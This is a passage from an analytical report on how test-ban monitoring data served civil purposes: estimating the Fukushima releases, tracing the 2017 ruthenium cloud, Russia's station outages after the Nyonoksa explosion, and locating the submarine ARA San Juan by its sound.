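At Fukushima everyone knew the source, so the CTBTO calculated the cloud's path forwards from there. Each day it posted a three-day forecast on its secure website. At first it had no release figures, so it assumed a steady release totalling about 10¹⁶ becquerels, as much as a one-kiloton atmospheric test would release. It also ignored radioactive decay and the particles that rain washes out of the air. These forecasts could show where the cloud would go, but not how concentrated it would be. The CTBTO could estimate concentrations only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplied release figures on 24 March, according to CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*.

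The CTBTO says that its forecasts were "95% correct" because material mostly reached the stations within hours of the predicted time, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. The figure suggests more precision than the measurements allow. A filter that collects for 24 hours cannot by itself date an arrival to within hours, and the CTBTO's own accounts of some arrivals differ by days. The forecasts evidently got the general path right, since stations detected the cloud roughly when expected.

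Other organisations also forecast the cloud's path. At the IAEA's request, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) activated centres in Tokyo, Beijing and Obninsk on 11 March, and five others ran comparison forecasts. Austria's weather service, ZAMG, started its own simulation minutes after the first explosion. All these centres could make their forecasts from weather data alone, and the IMS readings allowed them to check the results.

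ZAMG also used the readings to estimate when large releases from the plant began. Its scientist Gerhard Wotawa argued in a magazine published by CTBTO (2011) that the cloud could not have reached California so early unless large releases had begun on 12 March. The plant's operator had first reported a much later start, so data from a station some 8,000 kilometres away provided an independent check on the company's account.

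### How much escaped

On 22 March ZAMG published the first public estimate of the release, based on readings from Takasaki and Sacramento. Wotawa gives the caesium-137 figure for the first few days as 40 petabecquerels (PBq, 10¹⁵ becquerels), but a later paper that Wotawa co-authored cites the same estimate as 66 PBq. France's radiation protection institute estimated 30 PBq. The Japanese government's estimates that year were between 7.5 and 16.4 PBq.

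Stohl, Seibert and colleagues made a fuller reconstruction in the later paper, *Xenon-133 and caesium-137 releases into the atmosphere* (2012). They divided the period from 10 March to 20 April into 324 three-hour intervals and the air above the plant into three layers, which gave 972 unknown quantities. They ran FLEXPART once for each, with a million particles per run, to find how a release at that time and height would affect every measurement.

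For xenon they had 906 readings from 17 stations, 15 of which belonged to the IMS. For caesium they had 1,494 air readings from 45 stations, 30 of them in the IMS, and about 1,500 samples of fallout collected in Japan. Even these could not settle every unknown, so the researchers began with a first guess based on the fuel in the reactors and the known sequence of events. They then looked for the release history x that made this sum as small as possible:

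J = Σ (modelled − measured)² / σₘ² + Σ (x − first guess)² / σ₉² + roughness penalty

The two σ terms are the uncertainties of the measurements (including model error) and of the first guess. The first part of the sum favours agreement with the measurements, and the second keeps the answer near the first guess unless the measurements justify a change. The penalty discourages implausible jumps from one interval to the next.

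The method estimated a xenon-133 release of 15.3 exabecquerels (EBq, 10¹⁸ becquerels), with a range of 12.2 to 18.3, more than twice the Chernobyl figure. For caesium-137, which matters far more for long-term contamination, it estimated 36.6 PBq, with a range of 20.1 to 53.1, or about 43% of the Chernobyl release. The measurements raised the caesium estimate by 70% from a first guess of 21.5 PBq. About 18% of the caesium fell on Japanese land, and most of the rest fell into the North Pacific.

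Xenon began to escape before the operators first vented a reactor on purpose, which suggests that the structures were already leaking. Caesium emissions dropped sharply on 19 March, when crews began spraying water on the spent fuel pool of unit 4. Stohl and colleagues took this as a sign that the pool had been releasing caesium, but that inference is weaker because their calculation combined emissions from all the units and could not separate the pool from the reactors.

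Stohl and colleagues also found that IMS readings alone were not enough to determine emissions precisely, especially those of caesium. Rain removes caesium particles from the air, so a low reading in America could mean that little was released or that rain removed much of it on the way. The researchers therefore added national and university measurements, many from Japan.

Rain doesn't wash xenon out of the air, which makes its release easier to estimate, but the estimated total was higher than the roughly 12.2 EBq of xenon-133 in the reactors when they shut down. An earlier version of the study put the release even higher, at 16.7 EBq, before the researchers corrected their treatment of radioactive decay. Iodine-133, which decays into xenon-133, explains another part of the excess because it added about 2 EBq after the shutdown.

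A follow-up study, *The total release of xenon-133 from the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power plant* (2012), tried a simpler approach that needed no model of the winds. By mid-April the xenon had mixed fairly evenly through the lower atmosphere at each latitude. The researchers could therefore treat the atmosphere as a set of boxes, one for each band of latitude, and add up their contents:

R = Σ AᵢHᵢCᵢ

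R is the total release, Aᵢ the area of a band, Hᵢ the effective depth of its air and Cᵢ the extra xenon measured there, corrected for decay since the earthquake. The correction is large because xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days, so only about one two-hundredth of the original amount remained by 20 April. This method gave 16.7 ± 1.9 EBq. Two comparisons with FLEXPART, using different weather data, gave 14.2 and 19.0 EBq. The study's preferred estimate of these two is 14.2 EBq, which matches what the reactors could have supplied once the iodine is included.

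*Analysis of Radionuclide Releases from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, a French study based on IMS data, estimated the xenon release at only about 6 EBq. That is hard to reconcile with three melted cores losing nearly all their xenon, which the Japanese government also assumed.

| Estimate | Xenon-133 (EBq) | Caesium-137 (PBq) |
|---|---|---|
| ZAMG, March 2011 | – | 40 or 66, first days only |
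| French institute, March 2011 | – | 30, to 22 March |
| Japanese government, 2011 | 12.2 | 7.5–16.4 |
| Stohl and colleagues | 15.3 (12.2–18.3) | 36.6 (20.1–53.1) |
| Xenon follow-up, three methods | 14.2, 16.7 and 19.0 | – |
| French study of IMS data | About 6 | – |

Research using IMS readings from the accident continued for years. *Estimation of the time-dependent radioactive source-term from the Fukushima nuclear power plant* (Schöppner, Plastino and colleagues, 2012), for example, used them to work out how the release changed over time. By 2017, about 100 scientific publications had used or quoted the readings, according to Watt and Kalinowski (2017).

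### The dispute over publication

When the accident began, about 120 states and 1,200 scientific institutions were receiving IMS data. The public was not, although anyone living downwind had an obvious interest in the readings. Butler reported at the time in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* that the CTBTO had a mandate to release radionuclide data about nuclear tests but not about nuclear accidents.

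Some of the strongest pressure for openness came from scientists who had worked for the CTBTO. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence researcher who had run its radionuclide development unit, told Butler that "all this should be totally open". He said that some member states, which he did not name, wanted all data kept secret. De Geer and Wotawa, another former CTBTO scientist, thought that a member state could use the data as it chose, though De Geer admitted that confidentiality was a "grey zone". The treaty's confidentiality clauses can be read to support either position.

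Austria's government agreed to publish after "a very short discussion", as Alexander Kmentt, the foreign ministry's disarmament director, recalled, according to CJR's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), written by a former CTBTO press officer. ZAMG put summaries and forecasts based on IMS data on its website. Germany and the Philippines followed. Daily traffic on the German radiation protection office's website rose from about 30,000 hits to more than a million.

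Wotawa reported that publication caused neither the panic nor the diplomatic complaints that might have justified secrecy, and that ZAMG had more online users in Japan than in any other country. Wotawa had a stake in defending the decision to publish, but the harm to public order seems to have come mainly from fear and rumour. Germans had rushed to buy iodine tablets, and some Bulgarians took useless medicines.

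The IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) also had to ask for the data. They sent requests on 17 March, six days after the earthquake, and CTBTO then began sharing readings and analyses with them. A year later an IAEA official said that the agency had received CTBTO data "within the first hour of the accident". That cannot be true of the radioactivity readings, because the plume did not reach the first station until days later.

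In an abstract collected in CTBTO's *Session on the 11 March 2011 Japanese Event and Its Aftermath* (2022), CTBTO staff acknowledged that they had responded without a preparedness plan. To remedy this, the CTBTO joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies in 2012. Governments and agencies had set up the committee after Chernobyl, and the IAEA coordinates it. According to CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response*, members maintain a joint emergency plan under which IMS readings and forecasts can contribute to a shared understanding of an accident. The CTBTO also signed a separate arrangement with the IAEA.

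These steps gave other agencies a regular channel but did not give the public a right to the readings. In the CTBTO's magazine, Wolfgang Weiss, a German radiation protection official who also chaired the UN's scientific committee on radiation, called for the readings to be shared with that committee, researchers and the public. He proposed that the CTBTO supply measurements and forecasts while health authorities interpret the risk, much as tsunami centres make their own decisions from raw seismic data.

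### What governments learned from the readings

The benefit was greatest for countries that were far from Japan and had few sensitive instruments. Bulgaria's radiation protection centre could measure radioactive material with its own equipment only once it arrived. The centre needed two or three days' notice, so it watched the stations at Stockholm and Freiburg. It identified 25 March as the first day of Fukushima's impact and used the readings to estimate doses and inform the public.

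Wealthier governments used the data alongside their own. Australia's radiation protection agency adjusted its model of the accident to match the Takasaki readings, then used the model to advise Australians in Japan. ZAMG combined CTBTO data with its forecasts to advise the Austrian authorities, and also advised Austrian Airlines on flights to Tokyo. Canada sent an aircraft to survey the cloud off Vancouver Island on 20 March. *Aerial Measurement of Radioxenon Concentration off the West Coast of Vancouver Island* (2011) reports that xenon levels there varied by almost a factor of two over 15 kilometres, detail that a sparse worldwide network cannot provide.

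The IMS was more sensitive than typical national monitoring networks. Stohl and colleagues put its detection limit for caesium-137 about a thousand times lower. But protecting people required far less sensitivity, since a network a thousand times less sensitive would still have detected a dangerous concentration. Outside Japan, the readings were useful mostly for reassurance. Governments could tell anxious people, with measurements to support it, that the cloud had arrived and was harmless.

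Inferring the reactors' condition from distant measurements was harder. In the first week De Geer saw plenty of iodine, caesium and xenon but little zirconium or barium, and told Butler that the data showed no sign of a large meltdown. In fact, all three cores had melted severely. Most of the less volatile material had stayed inside the plant, so finding little of it in the air was poor evidence that the fuel was intact. Later analysts inferred from the early appearance of tellurium-132 that the fuel had exceeded 1,000°C.

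Test-ban monitoring data was least useful to the people in greatest danger, the residents fleeing the plant. They needed to know within hours which valleys the plume was entering, and a station 200 kilometres away with a three-day measurement cycle could not provide that information. According to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *Japanese Authorities Sat on Data Showing Radiation Spread*, US military aircraft had collected suitable readings, but Japanese authorities failed to disclose them, and some evacuees fled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

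### Contaminated detectors and a gift from Japan

The accident impaired the Takasaki station, which had measured it most closely. Power cuts stopped the cooling of the germanium detector, so the station could not measure its most radioactive filter. Radioactive air entered the building and left caesium behind, which kept showing up in measurements even when the outside air was probably clean. The xenon detector received far more gas than it could measure, and leftover xenon distorted the next samples, a problem known as the "memory effect". To limit the contamination, the operator cut the air flow from 900 to 300 cubic metres an hour.

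A small nuclear test in those weeks would have been harder to recognise. Between mid-March and mid-June, more than 400 samples contained several fission products, a combination that would normally alert analysts to a possible explosion. The xenon release was roughly 1,500 times the activity that the CTBTO assumed for a one-kiloton test. Analysts could still have looked for unusual ratios between isotopes, but the background was much stronger. Thousands of aftershocks also delayed the seismic analysts' reviewed bulletins.

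Sharing the data caused none of this, because the cloud would have contaminated Takasaki even if the CTBTO had kept every reading secret. The civil use only added work for staff, who had to prepare daily forecasts and briefings and handle outside requests. The damage to test monitoring was temporary. Takasaki detected xenon linked to North Korea's February 2013 test, as Oleson (2015) notes in *Beyond the bomb*. The CTBTO also gained experience with a large real release, and afterwards improved its equipment, software and procedures.

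After the Fukushima accident, Japan gave the CTBTO more than $730,000 to improve its atmospheric transport modelling, according to the CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* (2012). This is better evidence that civil uses win political support than anything from tsunami warning, because the gift paid for a tool that had just proved useful. But the gift was small beside a yearly budget of more than $100 million, and Japan was already a committed member. Japan also had a particular reason to be grateful. Its ambassador praised the CTBTO for showing that concentrations of radioactive material were far below harmful levels, a finding that helped to calm fears abroad about the accident.

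## Ruthenium in 2017 and the White Sea explosion of 2019: data a member state did not welcome

Japan welcomed the Fukushima readings, but Russia had reason not to welcome monitoring data in 2017, when a radioactive cloud over Europe appeared to come from a Russian plant, or in 2019, when a secret weapon exploded on the White Sea. Russia denied responsibility for the cloud and disclosed little about the explosion. Because it operates the monitoring stations on its own territory, it could also withhold their data.

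### A cloud nobody claimed

On Monday 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory reported ruthenium-106 in Milan's air to the Ring of Five, an informal network of European laboratories that measure airborne radioactivity. Most of these laboratories change their weekly filters on Mondays, and reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day. Ruthenium-106 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about a year, and it had not appeared across the continent since Chernobyl.

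*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiled more than 1,120 air readings. The highest, 176 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre at Zimnicea in Romania, was harmless. According to IRSN (2018), France's radiation protection institute, breathing air with nearly six times that concentration for a year would give a person half the annual dose limit for the public, and this cloud usually passed within three days.

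IMS stations found traces much farther away, in Guadeloupe, Florida, Kuwait, Mongolia and central and eastern Russia. A nuclear explosion can also release ruthenium-106, so the CTBTO's analysts had a reason under the treaty to look for it. But Masson and colleagues could include only IMS readings that others had already published. The CTBTO gave them analysis results under a research contract that kept the raw data confidential. The public evidence about the source therefore comes mainly from national networks.

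### Tracing it to the Urals

A reactor accident would have released iodine, caesium and other radioactive elements, but the monitoring filters held only ruthenium. This pointed to reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel. If the acid solution used in reprocessing gets too hot, ruthenium can turn into a gas that escapes through filters designed to stop particles. Medical sources also contain ruthenium-106, but it would have taken about 25 million typical ones to supply the estimated release of 250 terabecquerels (250 × 10¹² becquerels).

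To locate the source, IRSN divided the map into a grid of 720 possible release points. For each point, it calculated the daily releases that would best reproduce 368 measurements from 161 stations, then the share of modelled concentrations that came within a factor of two of the measured ones. This share was above 40% for points between the Volga and the Urals, about 30% at the Russian–Ukrainian border and below 20% in western Europe. Even the best scores were modest, but the steep fall outside the Volga–Urals region is good evidence that the release happened there. IRSN estimated that 100 to 300 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, a few grams, escaped in less than a day between 25 and 28 September.

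That region contains Mayak, a large nuclear complex that reprocesses fuel, but also another nuclear centre at Dimitrovgrad. Several clues favour Mayak:

- Air that reached Zimnicea around the time of the peak had passed close to Mayak on 25 or 26 September.
- Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, measured some of the heaviest fallout within 20 kilometres of the plant. Masson and colleagues warn that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear sites have more monitors around them.
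- The ruthenium was unusually young, which fits a special order that Mayak was working on.

The age comes from a second isotope, ruthenium-103, which a few sensitive laboratories also detected. It has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 for ruthenium-106, so the ratio between the two halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor:

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/44)

Here t is the time in days and R₀ is the starting ratio, which depends on the reactor and its fuel. From the measured ratio of about 0.00027, Masson and colleagues estimated an age of 530 to 590 days. Western plants normally wait at least four years before reprocessing. But a physics experiment at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory had ordered a compact and extremely radioactive cerium-144 source from Mayak, and fresher fuel would have made it easier to produce. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release.

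Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna, a further test that did not depend on radioactive decay. The isotope ratios matched fully used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one version, the VVER-440. The result also counts against a military explanation, because lightly used military fuel would have left different ratios. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that some people have linked the ruthenium to tests of that Russian weapon.

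### Russia's denial

On 7 October 2017 the IAEA asked 43 states for measurements and possible sources. Two days later, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a release there. In November Roshydromet acknowledged that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, and Mayak immediately denied being the source. Mayak's parent company, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, said there had been no incidents at any of its sites.

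In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. This explanation fails because space agencies knew of no missing satellite, concentrations were lower on mountains than at nearby low-altitude stations, and the short-lived ruthenium-103 would have decayed during a normal satellite's lifetime.

Russia's better argument came from an official at the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who said that a release from Mayak would have left soil concentrations around the plant hundreds of thousands of times above normal. CRIIRAD, a French non-governmental organisation, sampled soil at eight places, the nearest about 16 kilometres away, and found an abnormal level at only one. Masson and colleagues concede that the deposits were lower than one might expect, though so few samples could easily have missed a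 narrow plume. The timing is also unresolved, because Roshydromet's earliest positive fallout sample dates from 23–24 September, before the release time that IRSN calculated.

The Nuclear Safety Institute convened an international commission, which concluded in April 2018 that the data were insufficient to verify any explanation. Masson and colleagues call Mayak a "likely candidate", and the combined evidence supports at least that. But Russia had little reason to blame the CTBTO for the suspicion, because the cloud had crossed dozens of countries with their own instruments. Withholding data from the Russian IMS stations would not have hidden it.

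### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* reports that radiation in Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres to the east, briefly rose from a normal 0.11 microsieverts an hour to about 2. Rosatom attributed the accident to work on "isotopic power sources". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that on 21 August a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm that Russia had been testing a nuclear-propelled missile. The 2026 study of the Burevestnik missile concludes that the missile had a reactor on board and that an uncontrolled chain reaction occurred while a crew was recovering it.

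The CTBTO confirmed that one seismic and three infrasound stations had recorded the explosion. The nearest IMS stations that could detect a radioactive release were in Russia, and most of Russia's seven radionuclide stations soon stopped sending data.

| Station | Stopped sending | Plume due, in CTBTO's simulation | Position on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Not reported back |
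| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Not reported back |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Not reported back |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | – | Sending again |

The Fiji Times reported the CTBTO's dates for the first four stations. Early reports did not mention Peleduy, but Webb found that only two of the seven stations were sending data by 13 August, and the CTBTO later named Peleduy among those that had resumed.

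Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cites a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. The calculation does not rule out a shared fault, since one broken link could cut off several stations. Bilibino was far from the mapped plume, so its failure fits a network problem as well as concealment. The other three dated outages look more suspicious because each began on the day the plume was due or the day before. Deliberate withholding seems the more likely explanation, although nobody has proved it.

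A plausible motive was to protect the missile's design. The mix of isotopes could have given foreign analysts clues about its reactor, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggested that Russia wanted to obscure such details, according to The Moscow Times (2019). But Roshydromet itself then reported strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk. Pollack points out that these isotopes confirm fission but reveal little else about the engine. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so practically none would have survived the two-day journey to Dubna, and IMS stations would have had to rely on longer-lived isotopes.

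The stations may also have kept recording during the outage. When Peleduy and Bilibino came back online, they began sending the data they had not transmitted, so that data was delayed rather than lost.

### "Strictly voluntary"

The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, made the outage public on 18 August. He posted a simulation of the plume on Twitter, mentioned technical problems at two stations and said that all data were available to member states. The public could see the plume's possible path but not the stations' measurements. Two days later Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. Praising them publicly may have been sensible, because the CTBTO needed them to restore the data.

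Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, responded more sharply, saying that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) quotes a CTBTO spokesperson who agreed that data sharing was "not binding", in part because the treaty was not in force. The stations were operating provisionally, which depends heavily on the host country's goodwill.

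Ryabkov's argument about the mandate is less convincing. The treaty does not ban nuclear-powered missiles, but analysts still had to rule out a nuclear test, so the Nyonoksa explosion was at first a legitimate subject for verification. Only the use of the data to assess radiation safety or study the missile went beyond the treaty's purpose, and the same measurements would have served all three uses.

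Russia also told the IAEA that the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents did not apply, because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It relied on the device's military purpose to limit the involvement of both agencies. Independent measurements are most valuable when the responsible state will not provide its own, but that state also has the strongest motive to withhold them.

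How much Russia's control of the stations on its territory helps it depends partly on the wind. In 2017 the ruthenium drifted over Europe's dense national monitoring networks. In 2019 the simulated plume moved across Russia, and the University of Vienna's analysis found that it would not have reached an IMS station outside the country until about 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar. By then the material would have been much harder to detect.

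Russia probably would not have kept its stations running even if the CTBTO had said nothing in public, since the first two stopped eight days before Zerbo posted the simulation. Publicity may explain Ryabkov's complaint, but not those first outages. If Russia was hiding something, it was hiding it from the other signatories, which receive the data directly. A stricter ban on civil uses would therefore not have removed the motive for withholding data.

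The outages also weakened test monitoring, because for about a week most of Russia's radionuclide stations could not have helped the CTBTO confirm a nuclear test.

### Russia stays in the system

More reassuringly, Russia's experience may discourage other hosts from withholding data, because doing so kept little secret and caused some embarrassment. Both events became public within days, and the outage in 2019 attracted attention that routine readings might not have. Seismic instruments in Norway, outside Russia's control, also detected the explosion.

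Russia also stayed in the monitoring system. A survey published by Hiroshima for Peace, which also describes the outage, lists Russia among the states that had paid their CTBTO contributions. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but in April 2026 the CTBTO scheduled a course for Russian-speaking radionuclide station operators in Dubna, where one of the silent stations stands. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* names a service of the Russian defence ministry as co-organiser. Russia has reason to stay, since membership gives it data from every other country's stations.

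This makes a permanent break over unwelcome data seem unlikely, but it does less to prevent short interruptions. A host can stop transmitting for a few days, cite a network fault and then resume, while keeping its access to the rest of the network. Russia may have further occasions to do so, as Norwegian officials have since confirmed another Burevestnik test, at Novaya Zemlya, in which the missile flew much longer than before.

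## The submarine ARA San Juan, 2017: a wreck found with the help of sound

Argentina, unlike Russia, wanted all the information the monitoring network could provide. Its submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic in November 2017 with 44 people on board. Two hydroacoustic stations, both more than 6,000 kilometres away, had recorded a sharp noise from near its route. The CTBTO used the recordings to calculate a position that turned out to be about 20 kilometres from the wreck.

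### How sound crosses an ocean

Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. In the middle latitudes, its speed falls with depth as the water gets colder, then rises as the pressure keeps increasing. The slowest layer is roughly 1,000 metres down. Sound bends towards slower water, so waves that leave this layer in either direction curve back into it. Low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres this way without touching the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy. It also spreads mainly sideways, so its intensity falls roughly in proportion to distance rather than to the square of distance.

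This layer is the deep sound channel, or SOFAR channel (short for "sound fixing and ranging"). Dall'Osto (2019), in *Taking the Pulse of Our Ocean World*, notes that the treaty's hydrophones hang at depths that would crush a submarine's hull. In the middle latitudes, those depths are within the channel. Dall'Osto traces the name to a rescue system of the 1940s, which used the channel long before anyone monitored a test ban with it. Pilots who had come down at sea released small bombs or hollow discs that went off at the depth of the channel, and three or more listening stations located the pilots from the sound.

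Near Antarctica there is no warm upper layer, so sound is slowest at the surface. It therefore keeps bending upwards and bouncing off the surface or the underside of the ice. Sound taking different routes arrives at different times, which stretches a short noise into a long one. The San Juan's noise probably lasted less than a second, but the main signal lasted about 10 seconds at Ascension Island in the central Atlantic and about 30 seconds at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, which it reached through colder water.

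### From three hydrophones to a bearing

The stations at Ascension and Crozet each have two groups of three hydrophones, one group on either side of the island. The hydrophones in a group form a triangle with sides of about 2 kilometres. A sound from far away crosses the triangle as an almost straight wavefront, and the delay between its arrival at two of the hydrophones is

τ = (d cos θ) / c

where d is the distance between them, c the speed of sound and θ the angle between the line joining them and the direction of travel. With d at 2 kilometres and c at 1.48 kilometres per second, the delay is 1.35 seconds for a sound travelling along the line and zero for one that arrives square-on. A single pair cannot distinguish a sound on one side of the line from its mirror image on the other, so the station needs the third hydrophone.

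Software finds the delays by sliding one recording along another until the two match best. For a sound arriving nearly square-on, a one-degree difference in bearing changes the delay by only 24 thousandths of a second. The delays also show how fast the wave crossed the triangle. For the San Juan signals at Crozet, this speed was about 1,480 metres per second, the normal speed of sound in seawater, which confirmed that they had arrived horizontally through the ocean.

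Even a small error in the bearing matters at long range. For a source at distance D, an error of δ (in radians) moves the line sideways by

s = R sin(D/R) × δ

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. One degree at 6,000 kilometres gives about 90 kilometres. (On a flat map it would be 105, but lines that leave a station in slightly different directions spread apart more slowly on a sphere.)

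Arrival times are more precise than bearings. At 1.48 kilometres per second, sound takes nearly 68 minutes to travel 6,000 kilometres. If the assumed speed is wrong by 5 metres per second, the calculated distance is wrong by only about 20 kilometres. But analysts can calculate a distance from an arrival time only if they know when the noise occurred. If they don't, the difference in arrival time between two stations places the source somewhere on a long curve, and they must use the less precise bearings to estimate where. With a third arrival, they can calculate both the time and the place, as Dall'Osto explains.

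### Eight days to a position

The San Juan left Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, on 8 November 2017 for its base at Mar del Plata. It last made contact at about 10:30 UTC on 15 November. An Argentine legislative commission later found that water had entered the ventilation system the night before and caused a fire in a battery tank, according to Marine Technology News' *Ocean Infinity’s hunt for the Submarine San Juan*. The captain planned to descend to 40 metres so the crew could assess the damage and reconnect the batteries.

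At 13:51 UTC, less than three and a half hours after the last contact, something near the submarine's last known position made a short, loud noise. The sound reached Ascension at about 14:58 and Crozet at about 15:20.

Nobody noticed the two arrivals at the time. The data centre's automatic software looks for nuclear explosions and rejects most other signals to avoid false alarms, so it did not combine them into an event. Nielsen and colleagues (2021), a CTBTO team, describe in *CTBTO's Data and Analysis Pertaining to the Search* how staff began a special search on 20 November. Staff calculated bearings for the sounds recorded at the two stations since 15 November, kept those that pointed to the waters between Ushuaia and Mar del Plata, and then looked for pairs that crossed near the submarine's route. They had to separate the relevant sound from thousands of others, which in some cases took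 new algorithms, according to CTBTO (2017).

Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, Rafael Grossi, passed the result to the foreign minister on the morning of 23 November, El Cronista reported. The navy publicly described an "anomalous, singular, short, violent and non-nuclear event, consistent with an explosion", according to La Nación's *Energía atómica*, an article about Grossi's later election as head of the IAEA. Mario Zampolli, an engineer at the CTBTO, was more cautious, telling Reuters that the signal could be consistent with an explosion but that there was "no certainty about this", according to Daily Sabah (2017).

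The navy's spokesman also said the result matched an anomaly the US military had detected. Argentina might therefore have learned roughly where to look without the CTBTO. But the CTBTO made its measurement independently and published the time and coordinates.

If the noise came from the submarine's destruction, the crew died before anyone ashore knew they were in danger. A faster analysis could not have saved them, though it could have shortened their families' wait for news.

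### The station that supplied the second bearing

The Crozet station had been certified for only five months when the San Juan disappeared. An earlier station there was out of operation, according to *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands*. The United States, which has paid for much of the monitoring system without ratifying the treaty, then pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild the station, which is on French territory. CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* calls this the largest single contribution of its kind until then. CTBTO's *Completing the hydroacoustic network* says a cable ship left Cape Town with six hydrophones on 13 December 2016.

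Without Crozet, the hydrophone network would have supplied only one bearing, from Ascension, and no quick way to tell how far away the noise was. The next station, Diego Garcia, was no help because the island of South Georgia blocks the path. The American money was meant to complete the network for detecting nuclear tests, and it came well before the San Juan's last voyage. In this case, spending on verification made a civil use possible, rather than a civil use winning political support for verification.

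Station ownership also affected who could do the analysis. Britain, Australia and the United States have made the data from their hydroacoustic stations freely available since 2014, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022). The Ascension station is British, so anyone with the skill could have worked out the first bearing. That arrangement does not cover Crozet, so the second bearing depended on the CTBTO or a government with access.

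### A seismometer and a depth charge

The first position was a good guess with a huge margin of error. The CTBTO expresses this margin as an ellipse that should contain the source with 90% probability. The ellipse based on data from the two hydrophone stations was 974 kilometres long, 44 kilometres wide and larger in area than Belgium. It was long and thin because the arrival times had narrowed the position to a curve, and the bearings gave little information about where on the curve the source lay.

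A seismometer in Argentina, less than 1,000 kilometres from the source, provided the missing third arrival, a faint wave that had passed from the water into the rock. Adding this arrival cut the ellipse from 33,659 square kilometres to 748 but hardly moved the best estimate. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, announced the refined position on 28 November, according to El Marplatense's *Submarino* (2017). The seismometer is not part of the IMS, so the biggest reduction in the search area came from combining IMS data with a recording from outside the network.

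The navy then tested the hydrophones. On 1 December an aircraft dropped a depth charge, equivalent to about 102 kilograms of TNT, at a known position north-east of the submarine's last known location. Both stations recorded it clearly, and the signals arrived in the same sequence as on 15 November. Using only the hydrophones, the CTBTO placed the explosion 39 kilometres from the announced drop point, an error of well under 1% of the distance to the stations. This gave the searchers reason to trust the earlier result.

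### Why the search still took a year

The wreck lay 19.8 kilometres from the CTBTO's hydrophone estimate and 19.0 kilometres from the version that included the seismometer. The dimensions that Nielsen and colleagues give for the smaller ellipse put the wreck about 3 kilometres outside it. The ellipse had a stated 10% chance of missing, so this was no great failure, but a search confined to it would have missed the wreck.

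Even with the noise located, finding the submarine on the seabed required sonar close to the bottom. The San Juan was 67 metres long and lay in a ravine 920 metres down, according to Deep Ocean Search (2018), a company that assisted the search. The ships and aircraft that had rushed to the area were looking for survivors, and the rescue operation became a recovery mission after two weeks.

Argentina hired the American company Ocean Infinity, which had five underwater vehicles that could search without a cable to the ship. According to GeoGarage (2018), the company would be paid $7.5 million, but only if it found the submarine. Ocean Infinity says it committed to search for up to sixty days, and that three naval officers and four relatives of the crew joined the ship as observers. The search began in September 2018, and the company located the wreck on 17 November, after examining one of the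 suspicious objects it had listed from its sonar images.

This search began about nine months after the position was refined, and it took two months. The ravine and the 20-kilometre error help to explain the length of the search, but not the delay before it. A committee of Argentina's Congress blamed the defence minister, Oscar Aguad, partly for delays in hiring the company, Nueva Región reported, although members from the governing party dissented.

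### Better positions from bent and reflected sound

The San Juan's noise reached the hydrophones more than once. Some of the sound reflected off islands and underwater mountains or bent along the edge of South America, and arrived minutes after the direct signal. Standard processing in Vienna uses only one bearing per group of hydrophones and ignores these later arrivals, but two research teams showed how much information they contain.

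David Dall'Osto, an acoustician at the University of Washington, located the source of the noise using sound bent by the sloping sea floor. Dall'Osto (2019), in *Reducing ambiguity in hydroacoustic triangulation*, explains that the slope at the edge of a continent changes the speed of low-frequency sound in the water above it, so the sound's path curves, much as light bends on entering glass. Dall'Osto modelled one such path from the submarine's area to Ascension and treated the sound as an arrival at an additional, "virtual" station. For any assumed time of the noise, each arrival defines a curve of possible positions on the map. Three such curves meet at one point only if the assumed time is right. This method placed the source within 1 kilometre of the wreck. Dall'Osto also published it in a journal article, *Source triangulation utilizing three-dimensional arrivals* (2019).

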